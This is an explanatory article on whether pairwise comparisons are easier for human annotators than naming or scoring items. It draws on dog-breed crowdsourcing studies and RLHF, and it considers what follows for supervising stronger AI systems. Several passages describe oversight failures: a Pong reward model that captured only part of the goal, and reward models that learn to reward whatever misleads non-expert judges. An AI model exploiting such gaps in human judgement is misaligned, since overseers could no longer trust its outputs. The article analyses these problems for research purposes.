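# Pairwise comparisons and class labels: why comparing can be easier for human judges, and what follows for supervising stronger AI systems

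## Four kinds of question a judge can be asked

In pairwise comparison, a person looks at two items side by side and says how they relate, instead of describing each item alone. Machine learning researchers use it to sort items into categories when the people doing the sorting do not know what the categories are called, and to train AI systems, such as chatbots, towards the outputs that people prefer. Both uses rest on the claim that people find it easier to compare two things than to describe one.

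The judge, or annotator, is the person who answers the questions. A model can also stand in for that person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes training in which a language model supplies, at much lower cost, the comparisons or scores that people would otherwise give.

### Dog photographs and chatbot answers

*Crowdsourced clustering via active querying* (Yi Chen, Ramya Korlakai Vinayak and Babak Hassibi, AIhub, 2024) uses the example of building a vision system that recognises dog breeds from photographs. Experts who could label the photographs are rare and expensive, and the crowd workers who do small paid tasks online mostly don't know the breeds.

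*Naming* means answering a question like "What breed is this dog?", and the answer ("poodle") is a *class label*. Our judge can't answer that question, but we can also show the judge two photographs and ask whether the dogs belong to the same breed. This is *matching*, and the yes or no answer is a *similarity label*, which doesn't require the judge to come up with the word "poodle". We can also ask which of the two dogs is bigger. This is *ordering*, where the judge says which item has more of some quality, or which is better, and the answer is a *preference*. *Scoring* means giving a single item a number or grade on a fixed scale, such as a dog's weight in kilograms.

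All four questions can also be asked about text. Suppose an owner tells a chatbot that the dog has eaten some dark chocolate, and the chatbot produces two answers. One advises ringing a vet with the dog's weight and the amount eaten. The other explains, at length and with confidence, that a little chocolate does no harm. A judge who is not a vet could be asked to name one answer as safe or dangerous advice, to match the two by saying whether they recommend the same thing, to order them by saying which is better, or to score each from one to ten. Almost anyone who can read could do the matching here, but it would not show which advice is sound.

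In symbols, let y(x) be the category of an item x, and r(x) the amount of some quality that x has. Then:

- naming reports y(x);
- matching reports only whether y(x) = y(x′);
- scoring reports r(x);
- ordering reports only whether r(x) > r(x′).

A judge who names items without error can also match them without error, by naming both items and checking whether the names agree. Similarly, a judge who scores items perfectly can order them perfectly. The claim that comparing can be easier is that a judge can fail at the single-item question and still succeed at the question about pairs, which doesn't follow from the definitions. The definitions also don't settle much about fallible judges, because an error in either name can make the match wrong.

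Matching and ordering both concern pairs, but swapping the two photographs leaves the answer to "same breed?" unchanged and reverses the answer to "is the left one bigger?" *Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels* (Tate, Sugiyama and Uchida, 2026) uses both kinds of answer in tasks with two categories, positive and negative. The learning algorithm is given two facts about each pair: whether the items share a category, and which item is more likely to be positive. With 70% of items positive, and with the plain version of each method, training on both facts gave higher accuracy than training on orderings alone on all eight datasets, and higher accuracy than training on similarity labels alone on six. For handwritten digits, accuracy was 90.2% with both, 83.9% with similarity labels and 70.6% with orderings. Because the two questions draw out different information, evidence that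 people are good at answering one need not be evidence that they are good at answering the other.

### What the answers are for

Similarity labels mostly serve to build classifiers. Preferences have a larger role in current AI, because of the reward model.

A reward model helps when a system produces more behaviour than people can grade. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward, and it may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips of simulated robots or Atari video games, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip showed better behaviour. The judge could also call the two equal or decline to compare them. The researchers used the answers to train a *reward model*, which gives a score to any output,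 including those no person has seen. The system practised to earn higher scores while the researchers used new comparisons to keep correcting the reward model. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, which people can easily recognise even though it is hard to write a formula for them.

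Developers of language models use the same scheme on text. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes how annotators compare pairs of outputs, and their preferences are used to train a reward model that guides further training. It also cites a review that found that most major RLHF publications do not report how much their annotators agreed. Developers mostly assume that the judgements are reliable enough.

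*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise systems that know or can do more than they do. The term's meaning has shifted since 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, used it for the problem of objectives that are impractical to check often. Its example is a cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but put stray cellphones aside. The people in the office know what they have lost, but the robot cannot keep asking them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), uses the term for supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Asking more often does not help here, because the judge may not know the answer.

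The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, describes the basic idea of the remedies as replacing a hard judgement with an easier one that people can make reliably. For example, a person may be unable to assess a piece of code just by reading it. Easier tasks include judging with the help of another AI model, or judging a debate between two strong models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives a similar reason for urgency, which is that models already generate vast amounts of code and might come to produce millions of lines too complicated for people to follow. Replacing a score with a comparison looks like a modest case of the same idea. It may make the question easier, but it doesn't give the judge any help.

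### Where the claim about ease comes from

A frequently repeated version of the claim about matching appears in Hsu, Lv and colleagues' *Multi-class Classification without Multi-class Labels* (2019). They write that class labels can be expensive and that collecting them requires knowing all the classes in advance, while non-experts "may be able to more easily" say whether two instances share a class than identify the class. Vinayak and Hassibi had already written in *Crowdsourced Clustering* (2016) that crowd workers often cannot label items directly, but that "it is reasonable to assume" they can compare items and judge whether they are similar.

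Both statements explain why someone might want an algorithm that learns from pairs, and the work that follows is about the algorithm. Hsu and colleagues note that similarity labels can come from people or from existing class labels. For their supervised experiments they used existing class labels, so that they could compare their results with those of standard methods. A program looked up the categories of two images and recorded 1 if they agreed and 0 if not. In their other experiments, a neural network predicted the similarities. No person answered a matching question in any of the experiments, so the results don't show whether people find matching easier.

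Vinayak and Hassibi put questions to real workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, but they compared questions about two items with questions about three, not matching with naming. Referees seem to have found the premise that comparing is easier too obvious to question. On the review page for *Crowdsourced Clustering* (2016) at the machine learning conference NIPS, one of the six referees remarks that comparison "is much easier for human", and none asks for evidence.

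Later statements vary in strength. Chen, Vinayak and Hassibi call matching breeds "much easier since it does not require expertise", which is much stronger than "reasonable to assume". Tate and colleagues return to "may be easier", but they apply the phrase to both matching and ordering in one sentence, and they too generated their pair answers from true class labels. Researchers can at least test the claim about matching with people. *Mixed Membership Graph Clustering via Systematic Edge Query* (2020) used 900 photographs of five dog breeds and collected crowd workers' answers to similarity questions about fewer than a fifth of the 404,550 possible pairs.

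The claim that ordering is easier than scoring comes from Christiano and colleagues, who report finding it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores", especially in the robot tasks. In their introduction they limit this to "some domains". Unlike the remarks about matching, this claim is based on experience with people, but they give no figures for it. When they measured how the choice of feedback affects training, they tested simulated comparisons against the task's true reward and did not use human scores.

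*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states as an assumption that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. For example, a person may enjoy a meal they could not have cooked. The paper makes an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, because someone who cannot work out whether the answer is yes is in no better position to check a "yes". Leike, Krueger and colleagues think the assumption holds again once the system must also explain its answer, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

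These sources use "easier" in different senses. Vinayak and Hassibi use response time to measure how much work a question takes, while Christiano and colleagues refer to consistency. Both differ from accuracy, because a judge can answer quickly, agree with every other judge, and still be wrong. A quicker question would help with the cleaning robot, since the people in the office know the answer. When a judge does not know the answer, what matters is whether the comparison requires less knowledge.

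### The argument in five steps

Put together, these claims suggest a line of reasoning that leads from dog photographs to the supervision of advanced AI:

1. Matching needs less knowledge than naming. A judge who cannot say what breed a dog is can still say whether two dogs are of the same breed.
2. Answers about pairs are enough to learn from. Given sufficiently many of them, an algorithm can recover the categories, although no judge has named one.
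3. Ordering has the same advantage over scoring. A judge who cannot put a reliable number on an answer can still say which of two answers is better.
4. So comparisons can train reward models, which turn a limited number of preferences into a score for any output.
5. So comparisons help weaker judges supervise stronger systems, because the judge only has to recognise the better output and need not produce it or grade it.

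Each step can fail even when the others succeed. Matching requires a judge to know which differences matter. Chen, Vinayak and Hassibi report that in their experiment differently groomed poodles ended up in a cluster of their own. They present such finer groupings as a strength of the method, and for some purposes they are, but a judge who was asked to match breeds and separated these poodles has compared haircuts instead.

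Even if every judge matched well, the answers might not determine what one wants to know, however many one collects. This is the problem of *identifiability*. For example, similarity labels alone can't show which group is the poodles, and orderings alone can't show whether the better of two answers is any good. Success also depends on the judges. The guarantee that Chen, Vinayak and Hassibi give for their algorithm assumes that workers do better than guessing and err independently. If many judges share a misconception, the result is a *systematic error*, which more answers do not average out.

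The argument moves from matching to ordering by analogy. Whether two dogs share a breed is a matter of fact, but "better" may combine accuracy, clarity and tone, which different judges weigh differently. Evidence that people match breeds badly would therefore not refute the claim about ordering. They might still order chatbot answers more reliably than they score them, and the last two steps would lose only the support of this analogy.

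Good preferences can also produce a bad reward model. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the start of training, using simulated answers based on the game's true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley went on and on. Human error in the comparisons couldn't have caused this, because the answers were simulated. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the system learned to pursue that part.

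Supervising stronger systems adds another difficulty, because the judge may know less than the system. The contractors who compared clips of a robot could see whether it was standing up, but someone comparing the two chocolate answers can't observe what chocolate does to a dog and may well prefer the longer, more confident answer. UK AISI's agenda describes the general case, in which raters express preferences about the outputs of a model with more expertise than they have. It lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the sources of systematic error. A reward model trained on such preferences would give high scores to whatever misled the judges.

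## When matching is easier than naming, and when it is harder

The argument starts from the claim that matching needs less knowledge than naming. Whether this is true depends on what the judge already knows and how much they can tell from the two items.

### What each question demands

To name a dog's breed, a judge needs to know which breeds it could be, what they are called, and how to tell them apart. Norfolk and Norwich terriers, for instance, are both small, wiry-coated and short-legged, but the Norfolk's ears fold over and the Norwich's stand up. Someone who has never heard of these breeds can't name them, however good their eyesight, and someone who knows both names but has mixed up the ears will get nearly every one of these terriers wrong.

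To match two dogs, a judge doesn't need the list of breeds or their names. A judge who sees the two terriers side by side can notice that their ears differ without having heard of either breed. But the judge must still decide whether that difference separates breeds, since some differences, such as coat colour, do not. Matching therefore requires some knowledge of where one breed ends and another begins, and how much depends on the dogs. Almost anyone can see that a pug and a Newfoundland are different breeds.

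Class labels can conflict even when judges agree about the groups. *Permutation-Invariant Consensus over Crowdsourced Labels* considers annotators who sort items in much the same way but number the groups differently, so that one person's group 1 is another's group 3. In its worked example, a majority vote over the numbers gets 80% of the items right, while an algorithm that first works out each annotator's numbering gets all of them right. Similarity labels avoid this problem because swapping the names of two categories doesn't change any "same" or "different" label.

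Someone who knows the categories can break the naming question into easier parts. In *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory*, Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney (2013) take four dog breeds: Pekingese, mastiff, Maltese and saluki. They ask some workers whether the dog is small or large, and others whether its nose is snub or long. Of these four, a small dog with a snub nose must be the Pekingese. The workers don't need to know the breed names, but whoever wrote the questions had to know all four breeds and what separates them. Matching is more useful when nobody has such a list in advance.

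Matching may also feel easier because the judge supplies less information with each answer. Mazumdar and Pal (2019) point out in *Semisupervised Clustering by Queries and Locally Encodable Source Coding* that a name chosen from K categories can carry up to log₂ K bits of information, while a yes or no carries at most one. With five equally common breeds, a correct name carries 2.3 bits. A correct answer about a random pair carries only 0.72, because most random pairs differ and "different" is the expected answer. With 20 breeds, the figures are 4.3 and 0.29. The learning algorithm then needs more answers to make up for the difference.

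### Telling apart and identifying

People can tell things apart much more finely than they can identify them. In an absolute identification experiment, people hear or see one item at a time from a set that varies along a single dimension, such as tones of different pitch, and say which one it is. George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reviews several such experiments. Listeners made no mistakes with two or three tones, but often confused them when there were five or more. However many tones the experimenter used, the answers carried at most about 2.5 bits, which is equivalent to identifying six tones without error. Spacing the tones much further apart hardly helped. The limit was not in the listeners' hearing, since they could have told apart far more than six pitches by hearing two in a row.

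Stewart, Brown and Chater offer an explanation for this limit in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005). In their model, listeners compare the current tone with the one before it, recall which number the experimenter gave as the correct answer for that earlier tone, and count up or down from there. They keep no lasting memory of how each numbered tone sounds. The model fits the finding that answers depend on what the listener has just heard. If it is right, people compare even when the task is to identify, and turning the comparison into a number is an extra step at which they can make mistakes. The limit is well established, but the explanation is disputed because other psychologists have proposed models in which listeners store reference points in long-term memory.

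This limit doesn't apply directly to dog breeds. Miller noted that people can identify many more items when the items differ in several ways, which is how we recognise hundreds of faces and thousands of words. Breeds differ in size, coat, ears and muzzle, and a vet can name far more than seven of them. A novice who can't name a saluki has never learned what one looks like, which is a different problem from failing to hold a scale in memory. Absolute identification is much more like scoring than like naming breeds, because a score is a position on a single scale. The limit therefore supports the claim about ordering more than the claim about matching.

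### A judge who can only match by naming

Suppose a judge can tell whether two dogs are the same breed only by naming the breed of each. There are K equally common breeds. The judge names any dog correctly with probability a, and errors on different dogs are independent. Wrong names are spread evenly over the other K − 1 breeds, so each particular wrong name has probability e = (1 − a)/(K − 1). Vempaty and colleagues also assume that errors are spread evenly.

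If the dogs are both pugs, the judge correctly answers "same" after naming both correctly, which has probability a², or after giving both the same wrong name, which has probability (K − 1)e². So

P(correct | same breed) = a² + (1 − a)²/(K − 1).

If one dog is a pug and the other a Newfoundland, the judge wrongly answers "same" after calling both of them pugs, calling both of them Newfoundlands, or calling both by the name of some other breed. The probabilities are ae, ae and (K − 2)e², which gives

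P(correct | different breeds) = 1 − 2ae − (K − 2)e².

A judge who names 80% of dogs correctly, with five breeds to choose from, recognises a same-breed pair with probability 0.65 and a different-breed pair with probability 0.9125. One random pair in five is same-breed, so the judge's accuracy over random pairs is 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.9125 = 0.86.

The judge is therefore right 86% of the time at matching and 80% at naming, even though each match is made by comparing two of those same fallible names. Matching scores higher because it has a higher *chance baseline*, the accuracy a judge would get without looking at the items, not because comparing dogs is easier. Guessing a breed at random is right 20% of the time, while always answering "different" is right 80%.

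The same judge can look worse or better at matching depending only on the number of breeds:

| Number of breeds | Naming accuracy | Naming by guessing | Matching accuracy, random pairs | Always answering "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 68% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% | 86% | 80% |
| 20 | 80% | 5% | 96% | 95% |

Matching looks clearly harder than naming when there are only two breeds. It looks almost effortless when there are 20, but a judge could score nearly as well without looking, by answering "different" every time.

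A fairer way to compare the two tasks is to measure how much of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy the judge closes. When naming one of five breeds, the judge closes (0.80 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.75, of the gap. For matching, we can use equal numbers of same-breed and different-breed pairs, so that always giving the same answer is right half the time. The judge is right on about 78% of these pairs, which closes 0.5625 of the gap.

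That is 0.75 squared, and the relation holds for any K and a. The judge answers "same" more often for same-breed pairs than for different-breed pairs, and the gap between the two rates is (a − e)², where a − e is the judge's naming ability corrected for chance. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so a judge who matches by naming is worse at matching than at naming, unless the names are all correct or all random guesses. If people are better at matching, they must be comparing the items in some way that doesn't rely on naming them.

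An experiment should therefore report errors on same-class and different-class pairs separately, or at least how many of each it used. A single accuracy figure for matching can't be compared with one for naming.

### What crowd workers got right and wrong

*Mixed Membership Graph Clustering via Systematic Edge Query* reports the lowest error rate of the experiments on dogs. The experiment used photographs of pugs, Ibizan hounds, Pomeranians, Norfolk terriers and Newfoundlands, with 172 to 188 of each breed. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 642 workers judged whether the dogs in 76,950 pairs were the same breed, about 120 pairs per worker, and 9.90% of their answers were wrong. Same-breed pairs make up about 20% of all possible pairs, so always answering "different" would have been wrong about 20% of the time, roughly twice the workers' error rate.

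The workers could clearly match dogs, but we can't tell from their 9.9% error rate how they did it. Under the assumptions above, someone who named about 86.5% of the dogs correctly and matched only by those names would have the same error rate. It seems unlikely that so many workers could name an Ibizan hound, which suggests that most of them compared the dogs directly. The researchers describe matching as "arguably more accurate" than naming because it requires less expertise, but they did not ask anyone to name these dogs.

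In *Learning from the Wisdom of Crowds by Minimax Entropy*, Zhou, Platt and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to sort 807 photographs of other dogs into four breeds: Norfolk terrier, Norwich terrier, Irish wolfhound and Scottish deerhound. They kept the 52 workers who had labelled at least 40 photographs each, which left 7,354 labels. The average worker was right 70.60% of the time, an error rate of about 29%. *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) reports a lower error rate for the same data, 18.46%, after a majority vote among the workers who labelled each photograph.

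The error rates of 29% for naming and 9.9% for matching do not show that matching is three times as reliable, because the workers were different people, the baselines are far apart, and only one study reports excluding workers who had done little work. The choice of breeds matters even more, and it can favour either task. Zhou and colleagues used two pairs of breeds that look alike, one of terriers and one of hounds, and nearly all the errors fell within those pairs. Workers mistook 27% of the Norfolk terriers for Norwich terriers, but labelled only 1.6% of them as either hound. Both studies took 172 Norfolk terriers from the Stanford Dogs dataset, but the matching study had no Norwich terriers to confuse them with. When judged only on whether a dog was a terrier or a hound, the naming workers were right more than 98% of the time, which is better than the matching workers did on their five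 breeds.

Suppose a judge decides whether two dogs are the same breed by naming each one, and makes each kind of naming error as often as Zhou and colleagues' average worker, independently for the two dogs. This judge would correctly call two dogs of the same breed the same about 57% of the time, and a Norfolk and a Norwich different about 59% of the time, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin. The judge would correctly call a terrier and a hound different 98% of the time. Over random pairs from four equally common breeds, the judge would be right 78% of the time, against 75% for always answering "different". Showing workers pairs of these same photographs could test whether comparing ears directly is more accurate than this, but none of the studies discussed here did so.

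Chen, Vinayak and Hassibi provide two more sets of matching data in the 2023 paper behind their AIhub article. The first has 473 photographs of Norfolk terriers, toy poodles and Bouviers des Flandres. The answers, collected for the 2016 study by Vinayak and Hassibi, were wrong for 20% of the pairs, while always answering "different" would have been wrong for 33%. The second has 125 photographs of 20 bird species, three to ten of each. Workers answered one question about each of the 7,750 possible pairs and got 15.6% of them wrong.

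Always answering "different" on the birds would have been wrong only 4.9% of the time, because just 382 of the pairs show the same species. The workers' answers may still be useful, since a constant answer gives no information about which birds belong together, but the rarity of matches makes a "same" less trustworthy. The workers made about 1,209 errors. Even if they recognised all 382 true matches, they would have called about 1,209 other pairs "same", so at least three out of four "same" answers were wrong. When matches are rare, even a modest error rate on the pairs that differ can produce more wrong "same" answers than correct ones.

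Asking more people does not always fix such errors. On the dogs, Chen, Vinayak and Hassibi's procedure kept asking different workers about a pair until the answers clearly favoured "same" or "different". It averaged about 22 answers per pair and still got 12.5% of the pairs wrong. If each worker had been wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 21 workers would be wrong about 0.1% of the time. The researchers also set aside 134 of the 473 photographs because as many as 80 answers per comparison had not settled where they belonged. Many workers evidently made the same mistakes on the same dogs. On the birds, the procedure averaged 12 answers per pair and got only 1.69% wrong, though a simple majority of three answers on a random selection of pairs had done no better than single answers. The two methods ask about different pairs, so their error rates aren't strictly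 comparable. Mazumdar and Pal mention earlier experiments on Mechanical Turk in which majority voting sometimes increased errors.

Changing the question can also improve the answers. Vinayak and Hassibi showed workers three items at a time and asked whether all three belong together, only two do, or all three differ. For a fixed budget, these questions produced better groupings than questions about pairs.

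The gain seems to come from consistency. Three items form three pairs, so three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways. Only five of these make sense, because if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. Suppose a worker's impression of each pair is wrong 20% of the time, and the worker looks again whenever the three impressions contradict each other. The error rate per pair then falls to about 12% if all three items belong together, and to about 15% otherwise. A third dog may also help the worker see which differences are large and which are small, but the two effects can't be separated in these data.

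The overall advantage of the three-item question depends on how much longer it takes to answer than a pair. Vinayak and Hassibi assumed that it takes about 1.5 times as long. One of their referees objected that they gave no reference for this figure, and that if the true ratio were much larger, the same money would buy too few three-item questions to preserve the advantage.

### Films and faces

The dog photographs show most of what a worker needs to compare them, but film titles don't. Mazumdar and Pal chose 100 action films and 100 romantic films from lists on IMDb, and formed 1,000 pairs in which each film appeared ten times. Ten volunteers each answered 100 questions in at most ten minutes, without looking anything up. They gave 105 wrong answers to the question "Are both the movies 'action' movies?" The researchers also asked, for the same 1,000 pairs, whether the two films were of the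 same genre, and received 234 wrong answers.

Mazumdar and Pal explain the difference by what each question requires. A volunteer who knows that one film is a romance can correctly answer that the two are not both action films, even without having heard of the other. To say whether the genres match, the volunteer must name both genres and compare them, because seeing the two titles side by side reveals little about either film.

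The raw counts exaggerate the difference because the two questions have different baselines. About half the pairs share a genre, so a constant answer to the genre question would be wrong about 500 times. Only a quarter of the pairs consist of two action films, so always answering "no" to the action question would be wrong about 250 times. The volunteers made 47% as many errors as a constant answer on the genre question and 42% as many on the action question, which is a much smaller gap.

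The model of a judge who matches by naming fits these results fairly well. With two genres, a judge who names each film's genre correctly 86.5% of the time would make 234 errors on the genre question. If the same judge answered "yes" to the action question only after calling both films action films, they would make about 126 errors, close to the volunteers' 105. If the model is right, volunteers asked to name the genre of one film at a time would have been wrong about 13.5% of the time, well below the 23.4% for matching. The researchers did not ask that question, and they had only ten volunteers. Still, the experiment is a clear case in which people made many errors at matching because they lacked the knowledge that naming requires.

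Faces are hard to match for a different reason. People who don't know a face are poor at deciding whether two photographs show the same person, even though everything they need seems to be visible. In *Variability in Photos of the Same Face* (2011), Jenkins, White and colleagues asked British volunteers to sort 40 photographs by person. The photographs showed two Dutch celebrities the volunteers did not know, with 20 of each. The typical volunteer sorted them as if they showed seven or eight people. Dutch volunteers, who knew the celebrities, had almost no trouble sorting them into two.

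Someone who knows a face has learned how it changes with lighting, age, expression and hairstyle, and can ignore those changes. The British volunteers couldn't tell which differences to ignore, so they took pictures of one woman to be pictures of different women. The people who could match the celebrities were those who could have named them. Practice at matching doesn't seem to replace this familiarity. White, Kemp and colleagues, in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), tested officers whose job includes comparing faces with photographs. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. They did no better than students, although some officers were very accurate.

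The films and the faces suggest that for matching to be easier than naming, the items have to show the features that separate the categories, and the judge has to recognise which visible differences matter. Pugs and Newfoundlands meet both conditions for almost anybody. Norfolk and Norwich terriers meet only the first for someone who doesn't know that the ears distinguish the two breeds.

### Same in what respect?

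Any two things are alike in some ways and different in others, so "Are these the same?" has no answer until someone says what kind of sameness they mean. Nelson Goodman made this point in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) with the example of luggage at an airport. A bystander may notice the bags' shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about where each bag is going and whose it is. They would pair up the bags differently without any of them being wrong.

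Goodman concluded that calling two things similar tells us little unless we name the respect in which they are similar. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner reply in *Respects for Similarity* (1993) that people don't choose these respects arbitrarily, because comparing things helps to pick them out. In one of their experiments, people interpreted the same ambiguous drawing differently depending on which other drawing they compared it with. So people can often answer a vague question about sameness sensibly, because seeing the two things together helps them decide what to look at.

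That helps with a single pair but is awkward for a whole dataset, because different pairs can suggest different grounds for comparison. A worker who sees a pug beside a Newfoundland will think of breed, but the same worker may think of haircuts when shown two differently groomed poodles. Workers in the five-breed experiment were asked only whether the two dogs "belong to the same category". They mostly took that to mean breed, since the five breeds were so dissimilar that it could reasonably mean little else.

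In *It's just a matter of perspective(s)*, Jain, Seo and colleagues (2016) asked 20 workers to sort 25 simple images, which varied in shape, colour and size, into as many groups as they liked. Nobody told the workers which feature to sort by, and 85% chose shape, 10% colour and 5% size. Even those who chose shape disagreed on the level of detail. Some made one group of polygons and another of ellipses, while others divided the polygons into rectangles and triangles. If asked whether a rectangle and a triangle belong together, these two sets of workers would give opposite answers, and counting either answer as an error would be misleading. The images were artificial, and Jain and colleagues expect real collections to be more complicated.

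How finely a worker sorts images also depends on how much of the collection they see. A worker whose 25 images happen to include no triangles will sort them as though triangles did not exist. Someone who compares isolated pairs sees even less of the collection.

Gomes, Welinder and colleagues, in *Crowdclustering*, deal with these disagreements by giving each worker a separate description in the model. Workers sort small batches of images into groups, and the method converts each grouping into similarity labels. The model then represents every image as a point in an abstract space. For images at positions x and x′, the probability that worker j puts them together is

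P(same) = σ(xᵀW_j x′ + τ_j),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The matrix W_j describes which features matter to that worker, so someone who sorts by colour has a different matrix from someone who sorts by shape. The number τ_j describes how readily the worker puts things together. A person who lumps all polygons into one group has a higher τ_j than a person who separates rectangles from triangles.

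The method estimates the positions of the images and the workers' parameters together. It also looks for *atomic clusters*, small groups of images that workers tend to keep together whatever their criteria. These can be combined into larger groups without fixing the number of groups beforehand. In the example with the shapes, red triangles might form an atomic cluster. A worker sorting by colour would combine them with other red shapes, and one sorting by shape with other triangles. Gomes and colleagues report that their method works well on large image collections and may do better than the annotations of a single expert.

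Jain and colleagues object that converting a worker's groups into pairs loses the overall structure of the grouping, and that the method is expensive because each image has to appear in six random batches. Their own method keeps the groupings whole and looks for the largest set of them that could all belong to one hierarchy. For example, the division into polygons and ellipses fits into the same hierarchy as the finer division into rectangles, triangles and ellipses, but a division by colour doesn't. The result is the organisation that most workers prefer.

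Neither method shows which way of sorting the images suits a given purpose. If 17 of 20 workers sort by shape but the researcher needs the images sorted by colour, even an accurate account of the majority's view gives the wrong sorting. The researcher can instead tell workers what to compare, or show them examples of pairs that match and pairs that don't. For terriers, this means explaining that the ears matter and the coat colour doesn't. A worker who has learned this can judge whether two Norfolk or Norwich terriers are the same breed, and needs only the two names to label them.

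## Learning categories from same-or-different answers

Once people have judged thousands of pairs, a researcher still needs a *classifier*, a program that takes one new photograph and gives its category. The answers don't include any categories, but step two of the argument was that they are enough to learn a classifier from. This is nearly true if the answers contain no errors, although the number of answers needed can be very large.

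### From two lists to one predicted match

Hsu and colleagues start with an ordinary classifier, a neural network that turns an image into a list of probabilities, one for each class. With three classes, the lists for two images might be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). At this stage, each class is identified only by its position in the list.

If the two lists are independent, the chance that both images belong to the class in the first position is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. For the other two positions it is 0.06 and 0.01. The sum is the predicted chance that the images match:

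ŝ = f(x) · f(x′) = 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.49.

Mathematicians call this sum of products the *inner product* of the lists. Training then compares ŝ with the judge's answer s, which is 1 for "same" and 0 for "different", using a standard penalty called *cross-entropy*:

loss = −s ln ŝ − (1 − s) ln(1 − ŝ).

If the answer is "same", the loss for our pair is −ln 0.49 = 0.71. If it is "different", the loss is −ln 0.51 = 0.67. The two losses are close because the lists imply a nearly even chance that the images match, even though both lists give the first class the highest probability.

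Each training step changes the network slightly to lower the loss. A "same" answer raises the probability of the first class in both lists, and the loss would reach zero if both became (1, 0, 0). A "different" answer lowers that probability in both, which reduces their overlap. Other pairs that include these images then determine which image, if either, belongs in the first class. After enough pairs, the network puts most of the probability on one class for each image, and the researcher can discard the inner product and use the network to classify single images.

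After a "same" answer, the loss is low only if both lists put most of their probability on the same class. Two lists of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) are identical, but they give a match a probability of only 1/3, so the loss is 1.10. An older loss for pairs measured how much the two lists differed, so after a "same" answer it was zero for any identical lists, including these. Hsu and colleagues suspect that this is why training with the older loss often got stuck. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the six deepest networks trained with it had error rates of 72% to 81%.

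The new loss treats each answer as independent of the others, even when the answers about three items contradict each other, because tracking these links would take far too much computation. This does no harm when the answers are correct, since an image put in the wrong class still conflicts with some of the answers about it. When some answers are wrong, a method that considered them jointly could use the contradictions to find the errors, but this loss can't.

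### Results with error-free answers

Hsu and colleagues trained the same networks twice, once on class labels and once on pair labels, and measured errors on new images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and CIFAR-100 has equally many in 100 classes. Some of their results, each an average of three runs, were:

| Dataset | Network | Error with class labels | Error with pair labels |
|---|---|---|---|
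| CIFAR-10 | VGG8 | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 7.6% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet101 | 6.5% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG8 | 35.4% | 36.1% |

Training on pairs did not lower accuracy by as much as one percentage point in any row, and the deepest network did slightly better with pairs than with class labels. Hsu and colleagues take this as a sign that pair labels make a network less likely to memorise its training images.

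These pair labels came from the class labels, so they had no noise and cost nothing. Each training step on CIFAR-10 used all 4,950 pairs among 100 images, so one pass through the data used about 2.5 million pair labels, compared with 50,000 class labels. The experiment shows that pair labels contain enough information to train a good classifier, but it didn't test whether collecting them from people would be affordable.

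The method also tolerates some errors in the same-or-different answers. In another experiment, a network that had learned to match images from 882 classes predicted matches among images from 30 new ones. About a fifth of its "same" predictions were wrong, and it missed about a third of the true matches. A classifier trained on these predictions was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 71.9% for k-means, a standard method that groups images by their features and uses no pairs. When the researchers treated the number of classes as unknown and allowed for 100, the classifier scored 71.5% and k-means 34.5%.

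These results are experimental. Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2023) later proved in *Deep Clustering with Incomplete Noisy Pairwise Annotations* that the loss recovers the classes. They assume that the answers follow the match probabilities described above, that the network is flexible enough, and that each class has at least one item that belongs only to it. With enough random pairs, the learned lists then come close to the true ones, including for new items, though the classes may appear in a different order.

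Their guarantee is pessimistic. It requires roughly a million pairs for 10,000 images in ten classes, ignoring constant factors. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, 10,000 correct pair labels were enough for 92% accuracy, compared with 78% for k-means. They started from image features that another method had learned without labels. These features already described the images well, so the pair labels were needed only to divide the images into classes.

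### Groups without names

Pair labels cannot settle the order of the classes in the list. If we swap the first two positions in both lists above, they become (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and the predicted match is still 0.49. The same holds for every other pair, so the answers fit equally well whichever position stands for pugs. Ten groups can take ten names in 3,628,800 ways, and no number of similarity labels rules out any of them. (Orderings leave a different gap, because they don't fix a zero point for a score.)

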